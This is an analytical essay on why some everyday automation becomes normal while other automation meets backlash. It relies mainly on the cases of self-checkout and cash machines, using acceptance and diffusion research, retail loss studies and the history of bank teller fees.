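# Why people accept some everyday automation and resist other automation, and what this implies for AI agents

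## What normalization and backlash are, and how they are measured

Everyday automation means machines and software that do ordinary tasks, such as paying out cash, adding up groceries, cleaning a floor, braking a car or sorting job applications. Some of it became unremarkable within a generation, but some still draws lawsuits, vandalism and new laws decades after it arrived. The old question of why these outcomes differ now also applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own over many steps, such as browsing, buying, writing to people or running software.

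Cash machines and self-checkouts both let customers use a machine instead of a clerk, but only self-checkout is the subject of new state law. In June 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to impose staffing requirements on it, according to the employment law firm Littler. Most people would find it odd to regulate how many tellers a bank must employ per cash machine. Convenience alone does not explain the difference in treatment, since either machine can save customers a wait in a queue.

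A technology is normalized when people use it routinely and no longer dispute it in public. Resistance is any refusal or obstruction by an individual or group, from private avoidance to organised action. A shopper who always queues for the cashier, for example, is resisting self-checkout. Backlash is organised or widespread resistance that harms or restricts those who deploy a technology, through boycott, sabotage, lawsuits, withdrawal or law. A union that helps to win a staffing law has taken part in a backlash.

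These are all social outcomes, and none of them shows whether a technology is safe or good. Cigarettes became one of the most widely accepted products, yet *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983), the standard work on how new ideas and products spread, gave them as an example of a "bad" innovation. People who resist a technology may also have a sound objection.

### Use, approval and the absence of protest

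Researchers can check whether people have accepted a machine by measuring how much they use it, asking whether they approve of it, or looking for protest and treating its absence as a sign of acceptance. These methods can give very different results.

People often use things they dislike, especially when someone else made the choice. Sara Watson, a technology analyst interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2026), describes users who object that AI turns up in their software and devices "without demand for it". A count of active users would record many of them as adopters. Megan Cotter, a sponsor of the Rhode Island law, argued that grocery chains hope the public will slowly come to accept self-checkout, while many people still want a human cashier (Rhode Island Legislature, *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed*, 2026). Cotter is an interested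 party and cited no survey. But rising use would not refute her argument, because shoppers who find one staffed lane and a long queue may use self-checkout and resent it.

The choice of what to count also matters. Rogers pointed to American seat belts, whose use had levelled off at about 20 to 25 percent in the early 1980s. Nearly every car had belts by then, so counting installed belts would have suggested that almost everyone accepted them, when most people did not wear them.

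Silence is also an unreliable measure of acceptance, because people may not know that a machine made the decision. For example, a job applicant rejected by a program may get the same short message as one rejected by a recruiter.

Measures of approval can also mislead. Lanteri, Cappuccio and colleagues propose measuring "tolerance" separately from acceptance and trust. In their imaginary example, a robot carries heavy parts across a long hangar at an airbase. The ground crew finds it useful, reliable and even likeable. Within weeks, though, they have almost stopped using it and some have tried to sabotage it, because they fear losing touch with the team at the other end of the hangar and eventually losing their jobs. Because the example is imagined, it can't show how often this happens, but it shows how a survey about the machine itself could get favourable answers and still miss the reasons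 people resist it.

Normalization, then, needs more than routine use. The dispute has to have died down as well, among people who know what the machine does.

### Five automations

The first cash machines that stayed in use went into service in Sweden and Britain in 1967. A modern cash machine reads a card and a code, checks the account over a network and pays out notes, a job that once required a bank teller.

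Self-checkout spread widely in the 1990s, according to *Rhode Island and Costa Mesa Rules Show Lawmakers Are Increasingly Willing to Step Into Grocery Operations* (Food Trade News, 2026). The customer scans, bags and pays for the goods, while an employee watches several machines and steps in when one stops.

Robot vacuums reached the mass market in 2002, when iRobot launched the Roomba. The machine steers itself around the floor, and many newer models map the home as they go. A robot vacuum usually does work that its owner would otherwise do.

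Driver assistance covers features that brake, steer or control speed while a human driver remains responsible. Chrysler offered cruise control in 1958, and in the 1990s carmakers began to add sensors that help a car keep a set distance from the one ahead. Driverless cars, such as robotaxis, are a separate category because no human is responsible for the driving.

Hiring software goes back to around 1990, when large employers began to store and search résumés by computer. Later products score applicants on their résumés, test answers or recorded interviews, and employers use the scores to decide whom to meet. Applicants don't buy or operate the software.

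### Predicting who will use a machine

Most research on acceptance began in offices. *Quo vadis, TAM?* (Benbasat and Barki, 2007) describes how a software developer told Fred Davis, an information-systems researcher, about a new system that had a very well-designed interface but hardly any users, because people did not think it was useful. This case helped prompt the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM), which became the most widely used theory in the field.

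The model is based on two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how strongly a person believes that a system would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use is how strongly they believe that using it would take no effort. Both beliefs shape the person's intention to use the system, which leads to use. Ease of use also affects intention indirectly, because easier systems tend to seem more useful.

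Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, wrote a six-question scale for each belief and tested both scales in two studies with 152 users and four programs. Usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with the use people reported and 0.85 with the use they predicted for themselves, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. For ease of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. Usefulness accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in reported use (0.63 squared), which is a lot for a questionnaire. The 0.85 deserves less weight, because people who have just called a program useful will seldom predict that they won't use it.

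*User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989) followed users for 14 weeks. By the end, usefulness explained more than half of the variation in their intentions, and intentions correlated at 0.63 with actual use. Ease of use had a small effect that faded, and users' sense of what other people thought they should do had no effect. That may well be right for a program on an office computer, but it is a reason not to apply the model to public disputes, where other people's opinions matter a great deal.

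Later versions added social influence back. A well-known successor from 2003, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, merged eight earlier models and predicts use from expected performance, expected effort, social influence and practical support. Benbasat and Barki argued that years of additions had brought researchers roughly back to the general psychology from which TAM started. They also objected that researchers seldom asked what makes a system useful, and that they reduced the outcome to how much or how often people use it, leaving out the consequences of adoption.

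Rogers studied how an innovation spreads through a whole population. Adoption typically follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, then speeding up, then leveling off as few people remain to adopt. Five perceived attributes affect the speed: advantage over what came before, compatibility with existing values and habits, complexity, how easily people can try the innovation out, and how visible its results are. Poor compatibility can outweigh a large advantage. In one of Rogers's examples, health workers in a Peruvian village urged families to boil their drinking water. Local custom linked boiled water with illness, and the campaign largely failed.

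Rogers also criticized the field for what he called a pro-innovation bias. Most of the 3,085 publications on diffusion by 1983 assumed that everyone should adopt an innovation quickly, without altering or rejecting it. The bias arose partly because agencies that promoted innovations paid for much of the research. Rejected products were also harder to study, because they left few traces, while successful ones left records of sales and adopters. In addition, the field developed through studies of hybrid corn, which was profitable for the Iowa farmers who planted it. Researchers came to call the last people to adopt "laggards", which makes a considered refusal sound like slowness.

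The larger gap in both bodies of work, for explaining backlash, is that they describe only potential users. They leave out people who are affected by automation but form no intention to use it, some of whom go to court. Examples include a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi, a cashier whose hours shrink and an applicant rejected by a program.

### How private refusal becomes group opposition

Research on resistance studies the people who object to a technology. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2023) sorts their behaviour by intensity. Passive resistance includes excuses and delay, active resistance includes speaking out and forming coalitions, and aggressive resistance includes strikes, boycotts and sabotage. The paper places resistance and acceptance on one continuum that runs from disuse to use. People resist only if they perceive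 a threat, meaning they expect the technology to harm something they care about. Individual refusals become group resistance when people come to share the same perceptions, feelings and responses.

Much of this framework comes from Liette Lapointe and Suzanne Rivard, who studied physicians at three hospitals introducing clinical computer systems. At one, a community hospital, several doctors refused to type in treatment orders and kept giving them to nurses aloud. The doctors had at first complained separately that the program was slow. After some nurses refused to act on orders that weren't in the system, the doctors saw a threat to their standing with the nurses and complained to the chief executive as a group. The hospital's board barred six of the doctors who had refused to use the system from admitting patients. Doctors resigned, the emergency department could no longer function, and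 the provincial government dismissed the chief executive. About a quarter of the system's functions remained.

At the other hospital, a university hospital, doctors objected to a pharmacy module that they found inefficient and thought dangerous for patients. The residents threatened to hand back their keys to the system. The administrators withdrew the module for improvement and slowed the timetable, and four years after the start everyone was using the system. Two hospitals cannot prove much, and they differed in more than their managers' tact, but the software alone cannot explain why one project collapsed and the other succeeded. At the community hospital, the anger had shifted from the program's features to what the program meant for the doctors' position, and then to the people promoting it. By then, better features would not have resolved it.

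Nordhoff applied the approach outside the workplace, analysing 325 public comments sent to California's utilities regulator between 2020 and 2023 about paid driverless rides in San Francisco. Most commenters had shared the road with the cars, and only a few had ridden in one. Dangerous encounters came up in 76 of 2,283 sentences, as did the lack of a driver to exchange a glance or gesture with. Blocked traffic came up in 52, poor access for disabled passengers in 51, data privacy in 42, lost jobs in 19 and liability in 16.

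These counts are rough. A sentence counted toward a theme only if it contained at least two of that theme's preset key words, so illegal driving scored zero even though Nordhoff quotes residents describing cars that ran red lights and stop signs. People who write to a regulator are also not a representative sample of a city's residents. The comments are therefore good evidence of which threats opponents perceived, but weak evidence of how many residents agreed with them.

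A single continuum also handles some people poorly. A pedestrian who never used the technology cannot stop using it and so has no clear place on the continuum, and a shopper can scan groceries every week while supporting a law to limit the machines. It seems better to measure use and opposition separately. Researchers who look for resistance will also mostly study places where it broke out, a bias that mirrors the one Rogers found. His remedy, examining a failed innovation beside a successful one in the same population, would work here too. One complication is that what people finally accept may differ from what they first refused, because opposition can alter the technology itself. *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology* (Bauer, 1995) draws this last point from historians who treat resistance as a force in technical change.

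### The candidate predictors

Neither tradition supplies a finished account of when resistance grows into backlash. Together with the five cases, they suggest these conditions to test:

- Usefulness and ease: people object less to a machine that does something they want with little effort.
- Work transfer: they object more when a task moves from a paid employee to an unpaid customer, with a machine in between.
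- Human alternative: they object less if they can choose a person instead, without penalty.
- Liability: they object more if the loss from a machine's error falls on them, or if they must prove who caused it.
- Jobs: opposition is stronger when the machine threatens workers who can organise.
- Ownership and privacy: people object less to a machine that they own and whose data they control.
- Bystander risk: opposition is stronger when the danger falls on people who neither chose nor use the machine.
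- Judgement: people object more when the machine decides about them than when it does a chore for them.

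## Self-checkout and the transfer of work to customers

Self-checkout is the clearest example of work moving from employees to customers. At a staffed till, the cashier finds and scans each barcode, looks up the code for loose fruit and takes the payment. At a self-checkout, the shopper does all of this without training, and usually packs the bags too. The barcode scanner automated part of the job, but cashiers already had one. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025) therefore argues that self-checkout automates little of the cashier's work and mostly transfers it to the customer.

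The store still needs some staff. A shopper typically can't buy alcohol or cancel a scanned item without an employee's approval, and someone has to restart a machine that has stopped. ECR Retail Loss, an industry group that studies missing stock, surveyed more than 6,000 self-checkout attendants at nine large retailers for *Working on the 'Front Line' of Retail Self-checkout* (2022). It found that 59 percent usually worked alone and 38 percent looked after seven or more machines. Nearly two-thirds could not cope with their machines, or could cope only when the store was quiet.

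### Earlier transfers and the spread of the machines

Shoppers have taken over shop work before. In the early twentieth century, American grocery customers handed a list to a clerk, who fetched, measured and wrapped the goods. Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly in 1916 and had customers pick out the goods themselves. Self-service took a couple of decades to become widely popular, according to Gizmodo. Piggly Wiggly promised shoppers part of the savings, and one of its advertisements said self-service left women "free to choose for themselves". Few people today would call taking a tin off a shelf unpaid work. Saunders's later automated grocery, Keedoozle, opened in 1937 and failed, partly because the machinery rarely worked and employees kept having to help.

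The dial telephone also moved work from the operator to the caller. Dialling became normal, although the US Senate passed a resolution in 1930 to remove dial telephones from its offices, partly because senators objected to doing the operators' job.

The first self-checkouts went into a Kroger supermarket in Atlanta in 1986, according to DW's *Our love-hate relationship with self-checkouts* (2022). Moradi and colleagues report that 6 percent of US supermarkets had the machines in 1999 and 38 percent had them by 2003. By one recent industry measure they cite, 96 percent of grocery stores now have them, but self-checkout handles only 29 percent of US grocery transactions. A store with just a few machines counts as an adopter, so the 96 percent mostly reflects retailers' decisions to install the machines.

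Self-checkout spread in British supermarkets despite protest. Retail Gazette's *Rage against the machine* reported that the number of machines rose from 53,000 to 80,000 in about five years. In 2022, a petition against Tesco replacing checkout staff with machines gained almost 250,000 signatures, according to The Grocer, a British trade magazine. Pat McCarthy, the pensioner who started it, told DW that many disabled people can't easily use the machines. Self-checkout has become routine, but people still argue about it, so it does not yet count as normalized.

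### What happens to the cashier's job

Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 US states who had worked with self-checkout for at least a year. At a staffed till, they served one customer at a time and followed a set procedure. At self-checkout, several customers might want help at once, and almost every conversation began with a problem. One cashier said that thieves sometimes work in pairs, with one setting off an alert to draw the attendant away from the other.

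Attendants also had to police customers, and many attendants found this awkward or frightening. One shopper rang up some lemons as organic and called a cashier over to remove them. When the cashier noticed two unpaid items in the bag and asked about them, the shopper swore at the cashier. Stores mostly told staff not to confront suspected thieves, but still relied on them to notice theft.

Work at the staffed tills changed too, because shoppers with a few items went to the machines and left the cashiers with the full trolleys. The cashiers had to scan and bag these alone, sometimes while managers timed them. Some preferred minding the machines for this reason.

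To avoid accusing anyone, attendants often blamed the machine, telling a customer that the card had not gone through or that computers are like that. Moradi and colleagues plausibly conclude that if the machines become very accurate, attendants will lose this excuse and encounters with customers may become more hostile.

Twenty-two interviews can't show how common these experiences are. The researchers recruited partly through a worker-rights group and an online forum for frustrated retail staff, though people recruited later through a Facebook advertisement gave similar accounts. Nearly all the participants still had their jobs, so the study provides little evidence about cashiers who lost theirs. The larger ECR survey supports the accounts of conflict. In that survey, 32 percent of attendants reported violence or verbal abuse at least weekly, and those with more machines to watch reported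 it more often. But busier stores probably have both more machines and more quarrels, so the machines may not explain the whole difference.

### Who gains from so-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give self-checkout as an example of so-so automation, their term for technology that displaces workers but raises productivity only a little. Automation usually reduces the demand for workers by taking over paid tasks, but it also makes goods cheaper to produce, which leaves people with more to spend and creates work elsewhere. With so-so automation, the savings are too small to create much new work.

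Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout* cites an MIT task force that thought self-checkout probably raises productivity somewhat, since stores would otherwise have kept using cashiers. But this argument shows only that the machines are profitable for the store, whose accounts don't include the shopper's time.

In an invented example, six machines and one attendant replace three cashiers, and 90 customers an hour each buy $15 of groceries. The median US cashier earned $13.58 an hour in 2022, so the store saves two wages, or $27.16 an hour. It also loses more stock. *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018), written by the criminologist Adrian Beck for ECR Retail Loss, estimated the extra loss at about 1 percent of the value that passes through the machines, or $13.50 an hour here. The store keeps $13.66 an hour, or about 15 cents per customer, before paying for the machines.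 If a shopper's time is worth the same as a cashier's, each minute is worth about 23 cents.

| Change in time per shopper | Store's gain | Shopper's gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute saved | 15 cents | 23 cents | 38 cents |
| No change | 15 cents | 0 cents | 15 cents |
| One minute lost | 15 cents | −23 cents | −8 cents |

The store gains the same amount in every row, but the combined gain disappears once self-checkout takes each shopper about 40 seconds longer. Sales per paid hour triple however long shoppers take, which looks like a large rise in productivity. But if each of the 90 shoppers takes a minute longer, their extra unpaid time adds up to an hour and a half, three-quarters of the two hours the store stopped paying for. The table also leaves out the two cashiers, who lose their wages unless they find other work.

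Shoppers may misjudge whether self-checkout saves them time. A Kroger vice president said in 1987 that it took people longer but felt faster because they were doing the scanning, according to TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026). That is only one executive's remark, and a fair comparison includes time spent queuing. Someone buying milk can easily save several minutes by avoiding the queue behind a family's weekly shop, while someone with a full trolley will probably lose time.

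NCR, a leading maker of the machines, once claimed that a lane costing around $30,000 would pay for itself in 12 to 18 months, according to Gizmodo. In the example, six machines at that price, running twelve hours a day, would take about 18 months to pay for themselves if no stock went missing, and about three years with the losses.

### How mistakes become suspicion

Retailers' own data are better evidence on losses than vendors' brochures, but the studies are not fully independent. Beck's 2018 study used data from 13 retailers, but NCR, which sells self-checkout machines, helped to issue it, according to Canadian Grocer. NCR has no obvious reason to want evidence that the machines lead to lost stock, which makes that finding more credible. The attendant survey received funding from Everseen, which sells software that detects missed scans and benefits when retailers worry about missed scans.

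Beck's rule is that every 1 percent of sales that goes through self-checkout adds losses equal to 0.01 percent of all sales. A store that puts half its sales through self-checkout would therefore lose an extra 0.5 percent of its total sales. The 2018 report described this as a 75 percent rise in losses, while ECR's 2022 reports described it as a 30 percent rise because they assumed that grocers lose more stock to begin with.

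The newest study, led by Matt Hopkins of the University of Leicester for ECR and published in 2026, supports the general finding. Across 39 retailers, losses rose by an average of 22 percent in the year after self-checkout was introduced. They were also 33 percent higher in stores with the machines than in comparable stores without them, though Retail Customer Experience reports that the effect varied widely by retailer, type of store and customers. Retailers chose which stores got the machines, so some of the gap may reflect differences between those stores and the others.

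The share of the loss due to theft is much harder to determine. Retailers in the Hopkins study put it anywhere from 6 to 80 percent. The 93 retailers in Beck's *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (2022) blamed malice for 48 percent on average, and attendants guessed 51 percent. These are opinions, because a missed scan looks the same whether or not the shopper meant it. Honest errors are common. When one retailer rescanned every item in 20,000 randomly chosen baskets from customers who had used handheld scanners, 43 percent of the baskets contained a mistake. Beck estimates that a shopper with 50 items has a 60 percent chance of making at least one. That implies an error rate of just under 2 percent per item, and few untrained people could reliably do better.

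A shopper who fails to scan an item may have committed a crime, or may appear to have, whereas a cashier who does the same has made a mistake at work. Even The Grocer, in its report on the Hopkins study, described the 22 percent rise as theft, although the figure covers all losses. Self-checkout therefore exposes customers to suspicion as well as giving them more work, and retailers have designed the equipment with that suspicion in mind.

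The oldest control is the weight check. Scales under the bagging area compare the weight of what the shopper puts down with the recorded weight of the scanned item, and the machine stops if they don't match. A shopper who leans a handbag on the scales can also stop the machine. Some retailers switched the check off because it annoyed customers, but at one retailer in the 2018 study, stores whose machines had no weight check lost 147 percent more than stores with no self-checkout. Retailers have since added cameras that look for missed scans, screens that show shoppers their own faces, and gates that open only for a valid receipt. Critics say the gates treat every customer as a suspect. In *How AI and tech are changing in-store supermarket shopping*, one shopper told Which? that repeated checks had put them off self-scanning.

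Gentler methods also work. In the Hopkins study, more than 80 percent of shoppers corrected the problem themselves when prompted to check or rescan an item. Such prompts cost the store very little and let shoppers fix mistakes before an employee comes over.

### The retailers that pulled back

Several chains have decided that self-checkouts cost too much. Booths, a small supermarket chain in northern England, announced in 2023 that it would remove them from all but two of its stores. The company told reporters, "We like to talk to people" (Fortune, 2023). Its managing director, Nigel Murray, has since claimed that service is faster, customers are happier and theft is lower (The Grocer, *Booths has less shrinkage and 'faster' service since ditching self-checkouts*), though he has an obvious interest in saying so. The two stores that kept the machines are the chain's busiest (Which?, *Unexpected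 item in bagging area*), which suggests that Booths still finds them useful when queues are long.

After a trial at about 200 stores, Target limited self-checkout to 10 items or fewer at most of its 2,000 stores in March 2024, according to CBS News' *Target is pulling back on self-checkout*. By the arithmetic above, the limit reserves self-checkout for shoppers who are likely to save time and sends the others to a cashier.

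Dollar General went further in 2024, removing self-checkout from 12,000 stores and setting a five-item limit where the machines stayed (Fortune, 2024). In the last quarter of that financial year, its losses fell by 0.68 percent of sales compared with a year earlier (Fortune, 2025). By Beck's rule, removing the machines could explain the whole drop only if they had handled about two-thirds of the chain's sales. Dollar General was also clearing excess stock and paying for more staff hours, and an analyst credited these changes with better-looking stores and higher sales (Grocery Dive, 2026). Its success is therefore decent evidence for staffing and tidiness, but weaker evidence against self-checkout.

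A company may remove self-checkout even if its customers like it, so these withdrawals are not simply a backlash. Dollar General's managers spoke of what customers wanted, but they also expected to lose less stock. The withdrawals may be temporary, too. IKEA dropped self-checkout in 2012, and the researcher Alexandra Mateescu told Gizmodo that retailers have periodically expanded and cut back their machines. In 2026, 36 percent of 340 retailers surveyed by Toast, which sells checkout systems, planned to invest in self-checkout, down seven percentage points in a year, TechSpot reports. This suggests that retailers' interest has fallen, and new staffing laws have started to add pressure.

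Amazon tried to eliminate checkout work instead of transferring it to customers. In its Just Walk Out stores, cameras and sensors record what each person takes, and Amazon charges them after they leave, so neither a cashier nor the shopper scans anything. A 2024 news report said that about 1,000 people in India had to review roughly 70 percent of the transactions in 2022. Amazon denied that the reviewers were watching shoppers remotely and said they were labelling data to improve the system.

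Amazon's checkout-free stores did not spread as planned. Amazon had reportedly hoped for 260 in Britain by 2024, but Which? counted 20 about three years after the first one opened. Which? attributed other supermarkets' slow adoption of the technology to cost. The Grocer reports that Amazon began removing the system from its US grocery stores in 2024, and that the technology seems to suit places with sudden crowds, such as stadiums. Shoppers' reactions may not have been the main obstacle, since a system can win shoppers over by sparing them work and still not be worth its price. The Which? reviewer who first tried the system found it "quite creepy" but later became a regular customer.

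### What shoppers say they prefer

The strongest evidence that shoppers don't resent self-checkout is a survey The Grocer commissioned of more than 1,000 British shoppers. In it, 54 percent preferred self-checkout, 30 percent preferred a staffed till, and 16 percent had no preference. Two-thirds thought their usual supermarket had about the right number of machines, and only 17 percent thought it had too many. Many also liked things a cashier can't easily offer. Going at their own pace appealed to 52 percent, and 29 percent were glad not to have to talk to anyone.

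These answers deserve more weight than a viral complaint or a petition, which records only the people who object. But the survey sampled only people who had used a self-checkout in the previous six months, which is a serious problem because it leaves out those who refuse to. If all of those people prefer staffed tills, they would need to make up about 19 percent of all shoppers to cancel self-checkout's lead. DW reported that a quarter of the people surveyed in a 2018 Canadian study refused to use the machines. The share in Britain today is probably lower because the machines have become so common, so self-checkout may well still be ahead, but it's not safe to say that a majority of all shoppers prefer it.

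Preference also depends heavily on how much people are buying. On a quick top-up trip, 79 percent used self-checkout, compared with 32 percent for a large weekly shop, as the time arithmetic predicts. Some of the use was reluctant, since 31 percent said they used the machines when no staffed till was open.

When asked why supermarkets were installing more self-checkout machines, 69 percent of respondents said to save money. Only 7 percent thought self-checkout might lead to lower prices. Piggly Wiggly offered its customers a share of the savings, but most shoppers today don't expect one. One man told a cashier quoted by Brookings, "I rang my own stuff up, so I work here," and asked for the staff discount.

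### Why some transferred work causes little resentment

Paying for fuel at the pump and checking in for flights online also transfer work to customers. Both are now ordinary in many countries, and most customers seem to regard them as conveniences, so the transfer of work alone probably does not cause resentment.

To pay at the pump, the driver only has to put a card in a reader, which saves a walk to the shop and perhaps a queue. Pumping the fuel is more work, but drivers in most places had taken that over before pay-at-pump. New Jersey still forbids them to do it. The pump measures the fuel and normally releases none until the card is approved, so the driver can't miss an item and the station has little reason to watch for theft.

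Online check-in gives passengers more work, since they have to enter their passport details and get a boarding pass. But they can do it at home, perhaps choose a seat, and skip a queue at the airport. Someone who makes a typing mistake may have to correct it later, but nobody will suspect them of theft, as can happen at a self-checkout. People who need help can usually still go to a desk. Online check-in seems much less appealing when an airline charges for that help, as Ryanair does when passengers arrive at the airport without having checked in.

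Fuel pumps and airlines differ from supermarkets in several ways, so these comparisons can't show which difference matters most. They do show that people don't always object when a company transfers work to them. People will do the work without much complaint when it saves them time and an honest mistake doesn't make them look like thieves. Self-checkout saves time for a shopper with a few items but often doesn't for one with a full trolley, and it puts both under suspicion of theft.

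## Cash machines and the choice of using a person

Customers also do a clerk's work at a cash machine, since they enter the amount and check the notes. In return, they can get cash when the bank is shut. According to Marketplace's *Happy Birthday, ATMs!*, banks typically opened from nine to three before cash machines were introduced. Many customers were at work during those hours.

### A slow start

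In 1960, the New York bank that later became Citibank put a machine called the Bankograph in several of its lobbies. It accepted deposits and gave customers photographs of their notes and coins as a receipt. The machine wasn't burglarproof, according to Invention & Technology's *Dollars Ex Machina*, so the bank ran it only during opening hours, when a teller could do the same job. It did not catch on. Its inventor, Luther Simjian, supposedly said that only prostitutes and gamblers who didn't want to face a teller used it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ATM is Dead. Long Live the ATM!*. The remark may be embellished, but a machine that does only what a teller can do will mostly appeal to people who want to avoid tellers.

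Barclays installed its first cash machine at Enfield, near London, on 27 June 1967. Customers had to buy £10 paper vouchers from a teller before they could use the machine. A version from 1968 used punched plastic cards, but it kept the card after each withdrawal and a clerk posted a new one to the customer, which could take several days. The early machines were also fragile, and a single faulty part could shut one down. They were worse than a teller in almost every way except their hours, but they were popular. An executive at the British arm of NCR, which makes cash machines, recalled that people heard about them by word of mouth.

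In the United States, Docutel installed a machine at a Chemical Bank branch in September 1969, and the bank advertised that the branch would "never close again". This machine read a magnetic stripe and gave the card back. It had no link to the customer's account, so the bank decided beforehand how far to trust each person. Its best customers could withdraw $50 three times a day, others once or twice, and some got no card at all. The country had about 2,000 cash machines by 1973.

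Many Americans were wary of cash machines. In 1977, a Detroit artist told The New York Times that machines had swallowed several friends' cards. Some banks gave away ice-cream coupons with their cards, and some paid employees 25 to 75 cents for each customer they persuaded to try a machine.

Citibank, which made the largest investment in cash machines, opened its New York network in Queens in 1977. By the end of the year, every branch in the city had at least two machines running day and night, according to Citigroup's *Focus shifts to retail banking*. John Reed, who ran the consumer business, insisted on two because he expected machines to fail. Time's *The Savings Revolution* reported that the network later grew to 468 machines, which handled about 30 percent of the bank's consumer business at half the cost of tellers. "People love them," said Walter Wriston, the bank's chairman. Wriston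 had a $225 million investment to defend, but customers could still choose a teller during opening hours, so the 30 percent is decent evidence that many of them found the machines useful.

The number of cash machines worldwide rose from about 54,000 in 1980 to more than a million in 2000, an average of roughly 16 percent a year.

### Citibank's $5,000 rule

In 1983, Citibank began reserving its tellers for customers with at least $5,000 on deposit. Everyone else had to use a machine. The bank reasoned that both groups would spend less time in line, according to *Breaking the ranks at the bank* (The Christian Science Monitor, 6 June). Customers with smaller balances asked whom they were supposed to talk to when their balance was wrong.

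The rule did not last long. It was still in force on 9 May, when The Christian Science Monitor's *A tale of two banks* (1983) complained that nobody at Citibank was atoning for it, but by 6 June the bank had given all its customers access to tellers again. According to Siegel's *The Computer That Calls Itself A Bank* (1984), customers' use of the machines had gone fairly smoothly until the bank tried to limit access to tellers. A Citibank executive played the episode down as a public relations miscalculation. Customers kept using the machines, making more than 70 million transactions a year by early 1984.

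Most comparisons between accepted and contested automation involve different machines, places and people, any of which could explain the result. In this case the machines, the city and the bank's customers stayed the same, and only the terms of use changed. The outcry followed the new rule, and the bank ended it by restoring the old terms. Poor design or a general dislike of machines can't explain the outcry, because both would have caused as much trouble in 1982, before the rule.

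This evidence still has two weaknesses. Nobody seems to have counted the complaints, so the size of the outcry is uncertain. Also, the people who complained may not have been the ones who liked the machines. If 30 percent of the business went through machines by choice, much of the rest came from customers who still preferred a teller, and the rule affected them most.

The rule was also unequal, since it forced only customers with less money to use a machine. The Christian Science Monitor argued that this inequality was the main offence, and that poorer customers would also have resented it if Citibank had given the machines to richer customers and the tellers to everyone else. This is a guess, and the early Docutel machines offer a little evidence against it. They too gave more to favoured customers, but the accounts of their launch mention no comparable outcry. People may mind being refused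 a new convenience less than losing a service they already had.

Unequal terms can drive customers away even when no automation is involved. When Citibank later introduced a $6,000 minimum balance on an account, some customers closed theirs and the bank offered an alternative with a lower minimum, according to American Banker's *Citicorp, Backtracking, Offers Lower-Balance Check Account*.

Experiments can separate the two causes better than the Citibank episode can. Reinders, Dabholkar and Frambach (2008), in *Consequences of Forcing Consumers to Use Technology-Based Self-Service*, tested reactions to self-service railway tickets and travel information. People who were forced to use the technology thought worse of it and of the railway company, and were less inclined to use either. Offering an employee as a fallback offset these effects. Wealth did not determine who had to use the machines,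 so compulsion alone can cause resentment.

Trampe, Konuş and Verhoef (2014), in *Customer Responses to Channel Migration Strategies Toward the E-channel*, studied how bank customers would respond if their bank pushed them towards its online service. They measured reactance, the unpleasant urge to recover a restricted freedom. Compulsion provoked reactance even in customers who already used the online service, so it is plausible that some of Citibank's willing machine users also objected to the rule. Neither experiment measured protest, but together they suggest that the $5,000 rule would have caused some anger even if it had applied to everyone. The unequal treatment probably made the anger worse, and it certainly made the rule easier to attack.

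### A fee for talking to a teller

Twelve years later, First National Bank of Chicago tried a softer version. Tellers remained available to everyone, but on 25 April 1995 the bank's parent company, First Chicago, announced that some customers with low balances would pay $3 for a teller transaction they could have made at a machine or by automated telephone.

The fee became a national joke within days. The talk-show host Jay Leno mocked it, and Representative Maxine Waters called for a boycott, according to American Banker's *Teller Fee Spurs Call for Boycott of 1st Chicago*. One rival paid customers $3 for using its tellers. Another, Harris, reported that its new-account activity rose by 80 to 100 percent in the following week, and its spokeswoman said that "banking is still a people business" (Roanoke Times' *Rivals have a ball with new teller fee* (1995)). Some of the mockery was evidently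 marketing, since by 2002 Harris was itself charging $2 for some transactions with an employee (Southeast Missourian's *Bank One eliminates teller fees* (2002)).

First Chicago retreated in stages. It first lowered the savings balance required for unlimited free teller visits from $5,000 to $2,500. A senior vice president said this was to simplify the accounts, then admitted that the outcry had played a part (American Banker's *1st National of Chicago Backs Away From Controversial Teller-Use Fees*). In 1996, the bank cut the fee to $1.50 on several accounts and introduced a checking account without one. In December 2002, its successor, Bank One, abolished the remaining $3 charge, which affected more than 400,000 customers. The head of its retail business, Charlie Scharf, said, "I really don't understand why we'd have it" (ATM Marketplace's *Bank One eliminates teller fee, acknowledges importance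 of the branch* (2002)).

The fee had a serious defence. William Isaac, a former chairman of the US agency that insures bank deposits, pointed out that customers who couldn't keep a minimum balance had previously paid a monthly charge, but could now bank for free if they served themselves. In American Banker's *Customers Vindicate First Chicago on Teller Fees*, he reported that deposits at the bank's machines had more than doubled and that its share of lower-income checking accounts in the Chicago area had risen from 11 to 16.4 percent. He also noted that 91.5 percent of customers had an account with the teller-fee option, which is less impressive because First Chicago had replaced its old checking accounts with the new ones. But the growth among poorer customers is hard to reconcile with the claim that the fee drove them out.

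People's threats to leave were also a poor guide to what they did. In an industry survey, more than 80 percent of bank customers said they would leave a bank that charged for tellers, but First Chicago said it had lost very few, according to American Banker's *First Chicago NBD to Cut Its Controversial Teller Fee on Most Accounts*. Politicians, rivals and the press criticized the fee, but most customers stayed and some changed their habits. The share of the bank's transactions made by machine or telephone rose from 75 to 80 percent in a year.

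Citibank took the opposite course a month after First Chicago's announcement. It had been charging customers with low balances 35 cents to use its machines but nothing to use a teller, which encouraged them to choose the service that was more expensive for the bank. From June 1995 it dropped the charge, along with its fees for home banking (Roanoke Times' *Citibank Vows to Eliminate Some ATM Fees* (1995)). The bank gave up about $11 million in revenue within months, but the number of customers enrolled in electronic banking nearly tripled to 125,000, and a fifth of those were new to the bank (American Banker's *Citi, Locked in Battle for N.Y. Share, Drops Some Fees to Lure*).

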